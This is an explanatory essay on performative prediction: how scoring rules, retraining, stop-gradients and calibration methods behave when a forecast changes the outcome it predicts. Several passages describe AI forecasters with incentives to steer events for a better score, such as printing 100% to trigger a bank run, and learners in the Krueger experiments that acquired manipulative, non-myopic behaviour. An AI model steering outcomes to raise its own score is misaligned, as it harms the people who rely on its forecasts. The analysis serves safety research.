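Oesterheld and colleagues use this to construct a counterexample for every strictly proper rule. They start with a world where f(p) = p, so any probability announced becomes the true one. For any forecast p* strictly between 0 and 100%, some other honest forecast p′ scores higher because G curves upwards. They then change the world slightly, so that the resulting probability lies a small fraction of the way from the announced one towards p*. This makes p* the only self-consistent answer and p′ slightly wrong. But if the pull towards p* is weak enough, the scores change so little that p′ still scores higher.

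For example, let f(p) = 0.03 + 0.95p, whose only fixed point is 60%. Announcing 60% has an expected quadratic score of 0.52. Announcing 100% makes the event 98% likely and has an expected score of 0.96. This announcement is off by only two points, so a check of the forecaster's accuracy would hardly reveal a problem. But it is forty points from the self-consistent answer, and it has made an uncertain event nearly certain. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are reaction functions with slopes below 1 whose highest-scoring report is almost at the opposite end of the scale from the only fixed point.

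To find out how common such counterexamples are, the researchers consider a smooth curve f drawn at random. They prove that, with probability 1, no report strictly between 0 and 100% is both optimal and self-consistent. At a fixed point, the cost term in the derivative is zero, so the report can be optimal only if the stake times the slope of f is also zero. This happens only if the rule gives the forecaster no stake at exactly that point, as in the earlier bridge example, or if the curve is flat exactly where it crosses the diagonal. Both coincidences have probability zero if the values and slopes of f are drawn from a continuous distribution.

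This result applies less to everyday forecasting than it may seem to. A forecast of rain does not change the chance of rain, so its reaction function is flat, and the same is nearly true of many other things people want forecast. The theorem's random curves have zero probability of being flat, although forecasters deal with such cases daily. The theorem also covers only whether the optimal report is exactly honest, so it treats an error of a millionth of a percentage point the same as an error of twenty points.

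### How large the error can be

At an optimal report between 0 and 100%, the two terms of the derivative cancel. For any smooth strictly proper rule with two outcomes, this gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p) / g′(p),

where g is the slope of G, which is the forecaster's stake, and g′ is the curvature of G, which sets how quickly inaccuracy becomes expensive. For the quadratic score, g(p)/g′(p) is simply p − 0.5. The campaign forecast is therefore off by 0.2 × 0.267, or about 5.3 points, and no reaction with slopes up to 0.2 can produce an error of more than 10 points.

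With more outcomes, g is a list of slopes, one for each outcome, and the equation becomes an upper limit. The error is at most the length of g times the greatest factor by which f stretches a small change in the forecast, divided by the smallest curvature of G. This follows because a slight shift from the optimal report towards the true probabilities can't raise the score, which limits how far the stake can have moved the report away from them. If f never stretches a change by more than a factor L below 1, the report's distance from the fixed point is at most the upper limit on the error divided by 1 − L. For the campaign, 5.3 points divided by 0.8 gives 6.7 points, which equals the distance from 70% to 76.7%.

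The choice of rule matters. Under the logarithmic score, the error with two outcomes is at most about 0.22 times the slope, compared with 0.5 times the slope for the quadratic score. The best report about the campaign is then about 75.2%, with a resulting chance of 71.0%. The logarithmic score also punishes a forecaster without limit for giving 0% to something that happens, so it never pays to announce certainty about an uncertain event. Under the quadratic score it often does. If f is a straight line with a slope above one half, the derivative rises with p, so any point where it is zero is the worst report rather than the best, and the forecaster announces 0% or 100%. (At a slope of exactly one half and a fixed point of 50%, every announcement from 0% to 100% has the same expected score, so the rule gives no guidance at all.)

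This also affects the bank with three self-consistent answers. The forecasts of 10% and 90% tied at 0.82 when only honest answers were compared. A system free to print any forecast does best by printing 100%, which makes the chance of a run 94.6% and gives an expected score of 0.892. Its best forecast at the low end of the scale is about 3%, with an expected score of about 0.844, so the system has an incentive to ruin the bank.

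### A rule that works for two outcomes

Since the error depends on the ratio of stake to curvature, a designer could look for a rule that keeps this ratio small everywhere. For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues do this by making G proportional to e^(Kp) for a large number K. Differentiating e^(Kp) multiplies it by K, so the ratio is 1/K at every p and the error is f′(p)/K. If K = 20, the best report about the campaign is 71.25%, the resulting chance is 70.25%, and the error is one point. A designer who knows an upper limit on the slope of f can make the error as small as they like by choosing a large enough K.

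The drawback is that the penalty for a given small misreport varies enormously with the true probability. With K = 20, it is about 28 times as large when that probability is near two thirds as when it is near one half, and almost nine million times as large near 90% as near 10%. Nobody would pay a human expert by such a rule, and an AI system trained on it would have very little incentive to get low probabilities right and might estimate them much worse.

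Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every proper rule with a guaranteed small error, not just the exponential rule, has stakes that vary exponentially, even if one considers only true probabilities between 25% and 75%. By their formula, if slopes of up to 1 are possible and the designer requires an error below one percentage point, the penalty for a small misreport must be at least seven times as large at some of these probabilities as at others. If the error must be below a tenth of a percentage point, the factor is more than 10^20.

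Even a perfect version of the exponential rule would only make the forecaster almost honest. Its stake in the event is positive at every p, so if there are several self-consistent answers, it prefers the highest, which for the bank is the 90% forecast. A designer could reverse the rule, using e^(K(1 − p)), so that the forecaster prefers the lowest answer and the bank probably survives. Like a bonus for the bank's survival, this requires the designer to decide which outcome is good.

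Regularisation, a standard tool in machine learning, adds a penalty to the score to keep a model's answers from moving too far. It can bring a performatively optimal forecast closer to a stable one. Oesterheld and colleagues reject it here because the penalised scoring rule is no longer proper, so a forecaster would misreport even probabilities that its forecast cannot affect, such as the chance of rain.

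### Why three outcomes are harder

With two outcomes, a forecaster that misreports has to move up or down the slope of G, and a designer can penalize every such move heavily. With three outcomes, the possible forecasts form a triangle, and G is a curved surface above it. The forecaster can then also move sideways, along a contour line of forecasts with the same honest score.

Oesterheld and colleagues use this to show that, with three outcomes and any fixed limit on how strongly the world reacts, no proper rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. They construct a world where a sideways change in the forecast moves the true probabilities uphill, towards outcomes on which the forecaster has a larger stake. The sideways error lowers the forecaster's expected score only slightly, because the stake points almost straight uphill, nearly at right angles to the error. The uphill movement raises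 the expected score by more than that. Making the surface steeper or more curved doesn't help, because every surface of this kind has a contour line with a suitable stretch, which the unfavourable reaction can follow.

The theorem gives a lower bound on the error, but the bound is small. When the forecast has little influence, it is roughly 0.013 times the limit on the slope, or about a quarter of a percentage point for a limit of 0.2. The unavoidable error may be larger than this, but the theorem does not rule out a rule for three outcomes that is much better than the quadratic score. It does show that no rule can achieve some levels of precision.

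### Errors in simulated worlds

Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations with the quadratic score to see how large the errors are when the reaction function isn't chosen to make them large. With two outcomes, they used straight-line reactions with slopes from 0 to 1 and varied the fixed point. For slopes up to one half, the largest error equaled the theoretical limit. For steeper slopes it shrank, because a line with a slope near 1 stays close to the diagonal, where every forecast is nearly correct.

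They then tried five possible outcomes. For each outcome, they randomly drew a list of the probabilities that would result if the forecaster announced that outcome with certainty. An uncertain forecast produced the average of the five lists, weighted by the probabilities in the forecast. They drew 1,000 such worlds and dropped the 52 in which the search for the best report hadn't finished after two minutes, leaving 948.

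| Measure | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the report to the true probabilities | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| Distance from the report to the fixed point | 0.152 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

These are straight-line distances between lists of five probabilities. Moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another gives a distance of about 0.10, so the typical error would matter to anyone using the forecast to make a decision. The limit based only on the strength of the reaction was far too high, exceeding the actual error by 0.40 on average. A version that also uses the forecaster's report exceeded it by only 0.06, but one can calculate that version only after the forecaster reports.

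The error depended on both where the fixed point was and how strongly the world reacted. It had a correlation of 0.41 with the fixed point's distance from an even spread over the five outcomes, and 0.31 with the strength of the reaction. This fits the argument about stakes, because under the quadratic score a forecaster who gives every outcome the same probability has no stake in which one occurs.

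The simulations show that substantial errors don't require a specially constructed world. But the average of 0.100 depends on how the researchers drew their worlds, so it should not be quoted as the expected error of an oracle. In these worlds, announcing one outcome instead of another leads to an unrelated list of probabilities, which is far more influence than most published forecasts have. Announcing an outcome also doesn't tend to make it more likely, whereas announcing a bank run does. The simulated reactions are straight lines, so they have no thresholds and, apart from degenerate cases, only one fixed point. Real reactions could make the problem much smaller or much worse, and only measurements of f could show which.

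The theorems and simulations also assume that the forecaster knows f and chooses its report to get the best score. Some training procedures instead adjust each forecast as if it had no effect on the outcome, and these can reach fixed points. Scoring advice about which action to take raises further problems, because the person asking sees only the result of the action they choose.

### When a belief affects its own truth

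Philosophers have met the same difficulty in the theory of rational belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes arguments that use decision theory to try to establish how people ought to form beliefs. In many of these arguments, a person chooses a credence, or degree of belief, for its accuracy, as one might choose an investment for its return. This works well as long as the facts don't depend on the credence.

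In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves examined cases where a person's belief affects its own chance of being true. In one, a man is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed. In another, a woman hopes for a promotion from an insecure boss who prefers diffident employees, so her chance of getting it is one minus her confidence that she will. These are the reaction functions f(p) = p and f(p) = 1 − p, applied to a private belief instead of a published forecast.

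An evidential epistemic decision theory recommends the credence with the highest expected accuracy, given that one holds it. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this corresponds to performative optimality. For the promotion, the theory recommends 50%, which is also the only self-consistent credence. For the leap, every credence is self-consistent, but under the quadratic score the theory recommends complete certainty of either success or failure. It ranks these two equally because its only criterion is accuracy, and falling into the chasm is as predictable as clearing it.

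Causal versions count only what the credence would bring about. In a "deliberational" causal version, the person keeps reconsidering until they reach a credence that looks best to someone who already holds it. Oesterheld and colleagues use a two-player game to describe the difference. One player chooses a report p and scores higher the closer p is to the other's choice, q. The other scores higher the closer q is to f(p). If both choose at the same time, the only equilibria are fixed points of f. If the reporting player goes first and knows the other will respond, it exploits the response and chooses the performatively optimal report.

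A causal theory therefore leads to self-consistent answers only if the forecaster thinks of q as something its report doesn't cause. This is natural when, for example, someone has predicted the report and acted beforehand, but much less so when a newspaper's readers withdraw their money because of what it printed. A causal reasoner who counts that effect has the same reason to exaggerate as an evidential one.

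Greaves found that a variant of causal theory handles most of her cases well, but that no theory she considered can handle one class of them. In the best-known example, Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten other children are indoors, can read her mind, and will certainly come out if she is certain that there is no child in front of her. If she believes her eyes, each of them comes out with a chance of one half, so her honest credences have an expected squared error of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she is instead certain that there is no child in front of her, her squared error is 1 on that question and 0 on the other ten, because she can be certain, correctly, that those children will come out. Under a theory that rewards total accuracy, she should therefore deny that the child is there, yet denying a child in plain view seems clearly irrational.

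Emily's trade resembles the sideways move in the triangle, where a forecaster accepts an error in one direction in exchange for a gain in another. Oesterheld and colleagues note that Greaves's agents knowingly adopt false beliefs only when they have beliefs about several propositions at once. Their own result needs only one event and holds for every strictly proper scoring rule.

Later philosophers have replied that Greaves's cases fail to separate a belief from the act of adopting it. A belief is good if it fits the world, whereas an act is supposed to change the world, so its consequences count. Emily might have reason to take a pill that made her deny the child, much as she might for a large sum of money, but the resulting belief would still be a bad one. This seems to explain convincingly why Emily's denial is irrational. It does not solve the newspaper's problem, because printing a forecast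 is an act and the score rewards that act. A system can rationally believe that the campaign has a 71.3% chance after its announcement and still announce 76.7%.

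## What retraining and repeated correction converge to

The system that announces 76.7% when its estimate is 71.3% accounts for the effect of its announcement. Most machine learning systems do not. Their developers fit a model to recorded data, deploy it, and refit it when its predictions go wrong. If people reacted to the predictions, the new data partly reflect the old model's influence. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out where this cycle leads.

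Here θ stands for a model's parameters, the numbers that can be adjusted, and D(θ) for the distribution of the data that arise once the model is in use. A loss, which is a score with the sign reversed, measures the model's errors. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected loss when each model is tested on the data it brings about itself. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower expected loss on the data that the stable model brings about. The data therefore change with the model in a search for the optimum but stay fixed in a test of stability.

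For a single forecast, let S(p, q) be the expected score of announcing p when the true probability is q. An optimal forecast is the p that maximises S(p, f(p)). A forecast p* is stable if p = p* maximises S(p, f(p*)). Under a strictly proper scoring rule, only p = f(p*) maximises S(p, f(p*)). As Oesterheld and colleagues point out, p* is therefore stable exactly when it is self-consistent, meaning p* = f(p*).

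Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. In one version, if a forecaster announces that the probability of heads is 1/2 + θ, the actual probability becomes 1/2 + μ + εθ, where ε is the strength of the influence. Under squared error, the stable forecast has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). Setting μ = 0.16 and ε = 0.2 reproduces the crowdfunding campaign, with a stable forecast of 70% and an optimal one of 76.7%. The two forecasts are equal only when ε = 0. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that if the loss curves upwards strongly enough and the influence is weak, every stable model lies close to every optimal one. For the campaign, their upper bound on the distance is 20 percentage points, three times the actual distance.

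### Announce, observe, announce again

Suppose a newspaper announces the same probability p for several hundred similar banks, then counts how many suffer a run. With enough banks, the share is close to f(p). Under a strictly proper scoring rule, f(p) would have scored best on this record, so a newspaper that retrains on the record announces f(p) next. It then observes f(f(p)), announces that, and so on. Perdomo and colleagues call the general procedure repeated risk minimisation. The radio station that kept correcting its last mistake was doing the same thing. If the announced probability stops changing, it is a self-consistent answer.

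The main theorem of the 2020 paper gives a condition under which it does stop:

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how much the data change when the model changes, β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the least upward curvature of the loss. If two models differ by d, the data they produce differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the loss differ by at most εβd. Because the loss has an upward curvature of at least γ, the best models for the two sets of data differ by at most εβd/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together, and retraining converges to the same stable model from any starting point.

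For a single event and squared error, β and γ are equal and ε is the size of the steepest slope of f. The condition then requires the slope to stay below 1 in size, which also guarantees a unique self-consistent answer. On the bridge with f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, each error is 0.6 times the size of the one before, so a station that starts at 80% gets within a tenth of a percentage point of the self-consistent answer after twelve corrections.

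Whether retraining converges depends on the loss function as well as on how people react. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' counterexamples, θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome y is εθ, and the loss is a positive constant times yθ, which has no curvature. The only stable model is θ = 0. The best response is θ = −1 to any positive outcome and θ = 1 to any negative one, so retraining from anywhere except zero alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small the positive number ε is.

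### The bank again

The bank with self-consistent answers at 10%, 60% and 90% violates the condition, because f has a slope of 1.225 at 60%. Near 60%, an error of one point in one forecast becomes an error of about 1.2 points in the next, so retraining moves away from that answer. The slopes at 10% and 90% are 0.40 and 0.64, so retraining converges to either answer once the forecast is close to it.

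| Rounds of retraining | Announced chance, starting at 59% | Announced chance, starting at 61% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.0% | 61.0% |
| 5 | 57.2% | 62.7% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 67.0% |
| 15 | 36.7% | 75.9% |
| 20 | 13.5% | 85.8% |

Every starting point below 60% leads to 10%, and every starting point above it leads to 90%. If two newspapers' first forecasts differ by only two points but fall on either side of 60%, one newspaper's bank will probably avoid a run and the other's will probably suffer one. With real data, chance can also push a newspaper's forecast across 60%. If the newspaper covers 300 banks, the observed share of runs typically differs from the true probability by almost three points.

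Retraining is therefore not biased towards predictable outcomes, whereas a system that maximised its expected score would print 100%. Oesterheld and colleagues think a system might be safer if its choice among self-consistent answers depended on accidents such as the starting point rather than on a goal. Developers can influence the starting point. If they first fit the system to years in which no newspaper printed forecasts, the rate of runs in those years determines which self-consistent answer it converges to.

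### When retraining never settles

Retraining can also fail to find the only self-consistent answer. Suppose officials are more likely to act against an outbreak the higher its forecast probability, so that the chance of a large outbreak is

f(p) = 1/(1 + exp(8(p − 0.5))).

This is a smooth version of the Covid example with the threshold at 50%. Its only fixed point is 50%, but the slope there is −2. A forecaster who starts at 60% and retrains after each round announces 31%, 82%, 7% and 97%, then alternates between about 2% and 98%. A high forecast makes officials act, the outbreak does not happen, and the forecaster concludes that outbreaks are rare. The next forecast is low, so officials relax. Each forecast in the cycle is off by about 96 points, and the average quadratic score is about −0.88, compared with 0.50 for always announcing 50%.

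A forecaster can break this cycle by changing the forecast in smaller steps. Perdomo and colleagues also analyse repeated gradient descent, which moves the model a limited distance after each deployment instead of refitting it completely. In the outbreak example, a forecaster who moves a third of the way from the last forecast to the observed frequency goes from 60% to 50.3% and then to 50.0%. A forecaster who moves four fifths of the way never settles, so choosing the step size requires some idea of how strongly people react. Smaller steps also can't make the newspaper settle at the bank's 60%, because in that case the observed frequency is always further from 60% than the forecast was.

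*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining converges on a broader class of problems when it keeps the data from earlier rounds. In the outbreak example, a forecaster who announces the simple average of all the frequencies observed so far moves from 60% to 31%, 57% and then 50%, and stays at 50%. The old data can help, even though they are out of date, because their errors point in opposite directions and offset each other in the average.

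For models with many parameters, finding a stable model can be hard for any known method, not just retraining. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, report a recent proof that finding even one can be PPAD-hard once the influence is strong, and nobody knows a fast method for PPAD-hard problems. They also consider the assumption of weak and gradual influence plainly false in many applications. For example, doctors often treat every patient whose predicted risk is above a fixed threshold, which can leave no stable model, as in the Covid example.

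Farina and Perdomo solve this by choosing at random among several models. They call a mixture stable if no single model would have done better on average on the data that the mixture produces. Stable mixtures always exist. The coin toss between 50% and 50.1% in the Covid example is very nearly stable, but an even mixture of 2% and 98% in the outbreak example is not, because always announcing 50% would have scored better on the same outcomes. Their algorithm also needs few deployments, which is useful because a platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day may release a new model only a few dozen times a year. However, the individual forecasts in a stable mixture need not be self-consistent, as the coin toss shows.

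Hardt (2026) shows in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that retraining can converge even when predictions very strongly influence the outcome, if the outcome also depends partly on something the model cannot change. In his example, a platform predicts how long visitors will watch each video and displays the videos with high predictions more prominently. The average watch time is α times the video's quality plus β times the prediction. If β is 2, plain retraining roughly doubles its errors each round. A large enough penalty for big predictions makes retraining converge to predictions proportional to quality.

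Those predictions are not self-consistent, however. With α = 1, β = 2 and a penalty weight of 4, they settle at a third of the quality, while the watch time they produce is five thirds of it. Every prediction is a fifth of what it should be. The videos are in the right order, which is all a platform needs to rank them, and Hardt says that the ranking, rather than the absolute numbers, is what survives. But a depositor who reads a bank forecast needs the number. (Hardt also shows how to calculate β from two rounds of retraining and so recover the stable predictions. In this example they are negative watch times, so self-consistency isn't much use here either.)

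### What the training signal counts

Retraining searches for self-consistent answers because it treats the last round's outcomes as fixed. Other training methods use the same quadratic score but let the outcome vary with the prediction, so the derivative of the expected score includes the term (4p − 2)f′(p), which rewards steering the outcome. A stop-gradient is an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant when calculating a derivative. Applied to f(p), it removes that term and leaves −4(p − f(p)), which is zero only at a fixed point. Treutlein and Hudson (2023) proposed training oracles this way in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, and the material is now an appendix to Oesterheld and colleagues' paper.

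Ordinary supervised learning treats the outcome as fixed without anyone adding an instruction to do so. After each event, the training program adjusts the system according to how a slightly different forecast would have scored on the recorded outcome, ignoring whether that forecast would have changed the outcome. Averaged over many events, these adjustments are the same as those with a stop-gradient, so if training converges, it converges to a fixed point.

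Unlike supervised learning, reinforcement learning usually takes into account the report's effect on the event, because the system tries various reports and the training program makes those followed by high scores more likely. A policy gradient method adjusts the probabilities of the reports, while Q-learning estimates the average score that follows each report and picks the report with the highest estimate. For the crowdfunding campaign, supervised learning ends at 70% and reinforcement learning at 76.7%, though both use the same scoring rule. The steering incentive may be too weak to matter here, since the average scores differ by only about 0.005. A learner that compared the two reports directly would need tens of thousands of campaigns to tell which is better. With the bank, printing 100% instead of an honest 10% raises the average score by about 0.07, which is much easier to detect.

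The choice of training method can also introduce steering. Developers often try many settings and keep those whose models score best. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that if the score comes from events the models influenced, this search favours models that influence those events in ways that raise their scores, even if each model learned by a method that ignores its influence.

### An experiment on hidden incentives

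Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this possibility in small simulated worlds. In one, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, A and B, that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But whenever the learner's prediction for B is above 0.5, A will be exactly zero in the next round. The learner can therefore accept a larger error on B now to make A easier to predict later.

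Learners that used ordinary gradient descent did not do this. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many learners run side by side and, at intervals, copies of the best fifth replace the worst fifth. With large populations, the learners often began to predict high values for B, even though the measure of accuracy had not changed. Ordinary gradient descent ignores the benefit in later rounds, but learners that have made their own later rounds easier score better and are therefore more likely to be copied.

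A similar test used a game in which an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always gives a higher reward in the current round, while cooperating gives a higher reward in the next. The agents' objective counted only the current round, so an agent that follows it should defect. Population-based training again produced cooperation. Q-learning without any selection among learners also did so in three of five runs, with the agents cooperating about 80–90% of the time. This is probably because an agent mostly repeats its last move, so its records show cooperation mainly after earlier cooperation, when rewards are higher. A system may therefore not be short-sighted even if its developers specified a short-sighted objective.

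Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited the next. This "context swapping" brought results on both tests almost back to normal, although cooperation still reached 20% with only ten learners and very frequent selection. Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news service, where showing an article raises readers' interest in its topic and readers who dislike what they see drift away. There, population-based training improved accuracy sooner, but it also changed the audience faster and readers' interests more. At the same level of accuracy, it changed readers more than ordinary training only once accuracy exceeded 60%, which suggests that weaker learners could not exploit their influence on readers.

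The researchers built an opportunity for steering into each of these worlds, so the results show that selection can find one, but not how often this happens in real systems. Six years later, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the tests with large language models. The nearest recent work is on text that becomes true of a model because the model was trained on it. The forum post *examples of self fulfilling prophecies in ai alignment* includes a proposal to train a model on invented documents saying that a certain training technique works. If the model then behaves as it would if the technique had worked, the documents' claim has become true. The post also links to research on whether training models on documents about reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) makes them do it. In all of this work people choose the text, so it doesn't test whether a model would choose answers for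 their effects.

### Would a text predictor seek self-fulfilling answers?

In the first stage of its training, a language model learns to predict the next word in texts that already exist. People disagree about whether a very capable system trained only this way would come to seek self-fulfilling answers.

The argument against expecting training to produce self-consistent predictions is that the training texts are fixed, so the model is never rewarded for changing them. If developers also exclude events that people influenced after reading the model's answers, training never rewards a self-fulfilling prediction. The model may not even be estimating the true probability. When it completes an article about a bank, it predicts what a journalist would have printed, which can be far from a probability p that satisfies f(p) = p.

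The best argument on the other side applies even if the model isn't rewarded for influence. Suppose a model has learned that a certain forecasting system is almost always right, and someone asks it to describe the coming month, including what that system will say about a bank and what will happen to the bank. A description in which the forecast fails is implausible given the system's record, and so is one in which depositors ignore a forecast they would normally act on. If the model revises its description until it is consistent, it ends up with a forecast that is right once people have reacted to it. The model has then found a fixed point just by looking for a plausible description, even if it doesn't know that it is the forecasting system.

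People can also carry out this search through the questions they ask. If they ask about the bank every morning and include yesterday's answer in the question, a model that accurately predicts their reaction will change its answer from p to f(p), as retraining does. Someone who tends to do what the model predicts will become easier to predict, and the person and the model may settle into an unintended pattern.

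These arguments make it plausible that a text predictor would arrive at self-consistent answers, but they give much less reason to think it would tend towards harmful ones. That depends largely on how it produces its answers. A system that searches for the single most probable story may favour predictable outcomes, because a story with fewer uncertain events can be more probable as a whole. A system that samples stories in proportion to their probability has no such bias. The arguments also assume that the model uses what it has learned about forecasters when it answers, and training on old texts doesn't determine whether it will.

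The case against is weaker once models learn from text that earlier models wrote. Hardt analyses a model that learns from a mixture of human text and its predecessor's output. If all the text comes from the predecessor, the new model reproduces it, so every model is self-consistent. If a tenth of the text is fresh human writing, the model's distance from human text shrinks by a tenth each round, and less than a tenth of the original distance is left after 22 rounds. This result assumes that each model fits its data perfectly and that people go on writing as they would have without the models. If people start to write about what the models predicted, or act on it, the human text is no longer a fixed reference.

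Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning after pretraining. A model rewarded for forecasting events that were over before training began still can't increase its reward by influencing them. If the rewards depend on live events or on readers' reactions to its answers, influencing those events or reactions can increase the reward, and the argument from fixed texts no longer applies.

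## How much a calibrated forecast can be worth when the world reacts

Whether a self-consistent answer exists, and whether retraining finds it, depends on the reaction function f. A forecaster who knows nothing about f can still guarantee calibration, provided the checks are slightly forgiving, even if the world reacts in whatever way makes the forecasts look worst. But such a forecaster can't guarantee that the calibrated forecasts will be any better than saying 50% every time.

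### A world that contradicts every forecast

A forecaster can start with a coherent set of probabilities for every possible sequence of rainy and dry days, and update them by the rules of probability as the days go by. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Philip Dawid proved that such a forecaster must be certain, before the first forecast, of turning out to be calibrated. But if it then rains on half of the days given a 30% chance, the forecaster can't correct for this without departing from the original probabilities. This problem would disappear if some starting set of probabilities were calibrated on every sequence of weather. Dawid doubted that one existed but did not rule it out.

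Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, settled the question in a single page. He let the chance of rain depend on the forecast x:

f(x) = x + 1/2 if x ≤ 1/2, and f(x) = 1 − x if x > 1/2.

A forecast of 30% then leads to an 80% chance of rain, and a forecast of 70% to a 30% chance. Since f(x) never equals x, if the forecaster uses any number often enough, the frequency of rain after it will not match that number. To refute a guarantee that covers every sequence, Oakes needed only one possible world where it fails. He did not claim that weather behaves like this.

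His example is fairly mild, though. A forecaster who says 50.1% every day will see rain on 49.9% of days, which is a negligible error. Dawid's reply in the same issue gave the harsher example that people now usually cite, in which the event happens exactly when the forecast is below 1/2. This is essentially the officials' rule in the Covid example, where every forecast was wrong by at least 50 percentage points. No amount of skill or data helps as long as the forecast can be read, or worked out, before the outcome occurs.

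### Drawing the forecast at random

One way to stay calibrated when the world reacts is to randomise the forecast. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, describe forecasting as a game against an opponent called Nature. Nature can prevent calibration if the forecaster doesn't randomise, but a forecaster who does can bring the stated probabilities as close to the observed frequencies as they like. This holds even if Nature knows the forecaster's method, the whole record so far, and the chance of each forecast being drawn, as long as Nature chooses the outcome before learning which forecast was drawn.

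A simple method shows why this works. The forecaster uses whole percentages and keeps a running total for each one. After forecasting 40%, for example, the forecaster adds 0.6 to that percentage's total if the event happens and subtracts 0.4 if it doesn't. A positive total then means that the event has happened more than 40% of the time after that forecast. The total for 0% is never negative and the total for 100% is never positive, so there are always two neighbouring percentages where the lower one's total is zero or more and the upper one's is zero or less. The forecaster picks one of these two at random, favouring the one whose total is closer to zero.

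Suppose the total is +3 for 49% and −1 for 50%. The forecaster announces 49% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4. If Nature makes the event happen, it makes the first total worse or the second one better, and with these odds the expected harm and improvement almost cancel. They also almost cancel if Nature prevents the event. So Nature can't systematically push the totals away from zero, and the average error shrinks until it is about as small as the gap between neighbouring forecasts.

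The error of such methods after T forecasts is of order 1/√T. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, prove that this is in general the best possible against an opponent who sees everything except the random draw.

Randomising does not help a newspaper, however, or anyone else whose forecast has to influence people by being read. Readers react to the printed number, so they act after the random draw. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) points out that if the other side decides after hearing the forecast, it can keep the calibration error at 50% or more. Randomising does help Holmes, who can pick a station by tossing a coin, because Moriarty has to choose his own without knowing the result.

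### Smooth tests

The other solution keeps the forecaster deterministic and changes how the forecasts are checked. In *Defensive Forecasting* (2018), which presents an approach first published in 2005, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer imagine a sceptic who gambles at the forecaster's odds. When the forecast is 30%, the sceptic can pay 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the event happens, or sell such tickets at the same price. If the sceptic multiplies a small stake many times over without ever risking debt, the forecasts were bad. The mathematician Jean Ville proved that any ordinary statistical test of the forecasts can be turned into a betting strategy of this kind, so this check covers those tests too.

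Before each forecast, the sceptic declares how many tickets S(p) they would buy at every possible forecast p, with a negative number for selling. S can be any continuous function. The forecaster studies S and announces p. The outcome y, which can depend on the announced p, is then 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The sceptic's money changes by S(p)(y − p).

The forecaster can make sure that the sceptic never gains a cent:

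- If S(p) = 0 for some p, the forecaster announces that p, and the sceptic doesn't bet.
- If the sceptic would buy at every price, the forecaster announces 100%. A ticket then costs a dollar and pays a dollar at most.
- If the sceptic would sell at every price, the forecaster announces 0%, and the sceptic gives the tickets away for nothing.

Since S has no jumps, there is no other case. The proof resembles the crossing argument for f(p) = p, but now only the sceptic's bets have to be continuous, and people may react however they like. This is a considerable improvement, because a forecaster can't control how officials behave but can agree with readers on how to check the forecasts.

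The survey *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) describes these forecasts as the result of correcting past mistakes, not of insight into the future. How good they are depends on which mistakes the sceptic looks for. Vovk and colleagues show that if the sceptic checks only whether the average forecast matches the average outcome, the forecaster ends up announcing 100% whenever the event has happened more often than the forecasts so far imply, and 0% whenever it has happened less often. If the forecaster is predicting rain and breaks ties by saying 0%, this means predicting with complete certainty that yesterday's weather will repeat. The sum of the forecasts never differs from the number of rainy days by more than one. But in a town where it rains at random on three days out of ten, the forecasts are completely wrong on 42% of days.

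A stricter sceptic checks the forecasts near every value separately, using bell-shaped weights so that the bets stay continuous. Vovk and colleagues call the resulting method K29. For each candidate p, it adds up the errors of past forecasts, giving the most weight to forecasts close to p, and it announces a p at which the sum is zero. On 1,000 simulated coin tosses, its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from the running frequency of heads. When the researchers added 1,000 tails and then 1,000 heads, K29 moved fairly quickly towards 0% and later back up, though it stayed near 50% for a while on the way.

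Randomising the forecasts is closely related to smoothing the tests. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) derives its result for randomised forecasts from its result for continuous bets by blurring the bets. Suppose a sceptic bets only when the forecast is below 50%. If the forecaster adds a tiny random error to the intended forecast, the chance of triggering the bet changes gradually as the intended forecast moves past 50%, so the bet is smooth on average. Very little randomness is enough, but the outcome must still be fixed before the random error is revealed.

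### 49.9% and 50.1%

In Dawid's world, defensive forecasts approach 50%. Suppose a forecaster announces 49.9% on half of the days and 50.1% on the other half. The event happens on every day with a 49.9% forecast and on none of the days with a 50.1% forecast.

| Days checked | Average forecast | Observed frequency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All days | 50.0% | 50% | Pass |
| Days whose forecast rounds to 50% | 50.0% | 50% | Pass |
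| All days, with bell-shaped weights centred on 50% | 50.0% | 50% | Pass |
| Days with a forecast of exactly 49.9% | 49.9% | 100% | Fail |
| Days with a forecast of 50% or more | 50.1% | 0% | Fail |
| Every second day, if the two forecasts strictly alternate | 49.9% or 50.1% | 100% or 0% | Fail |

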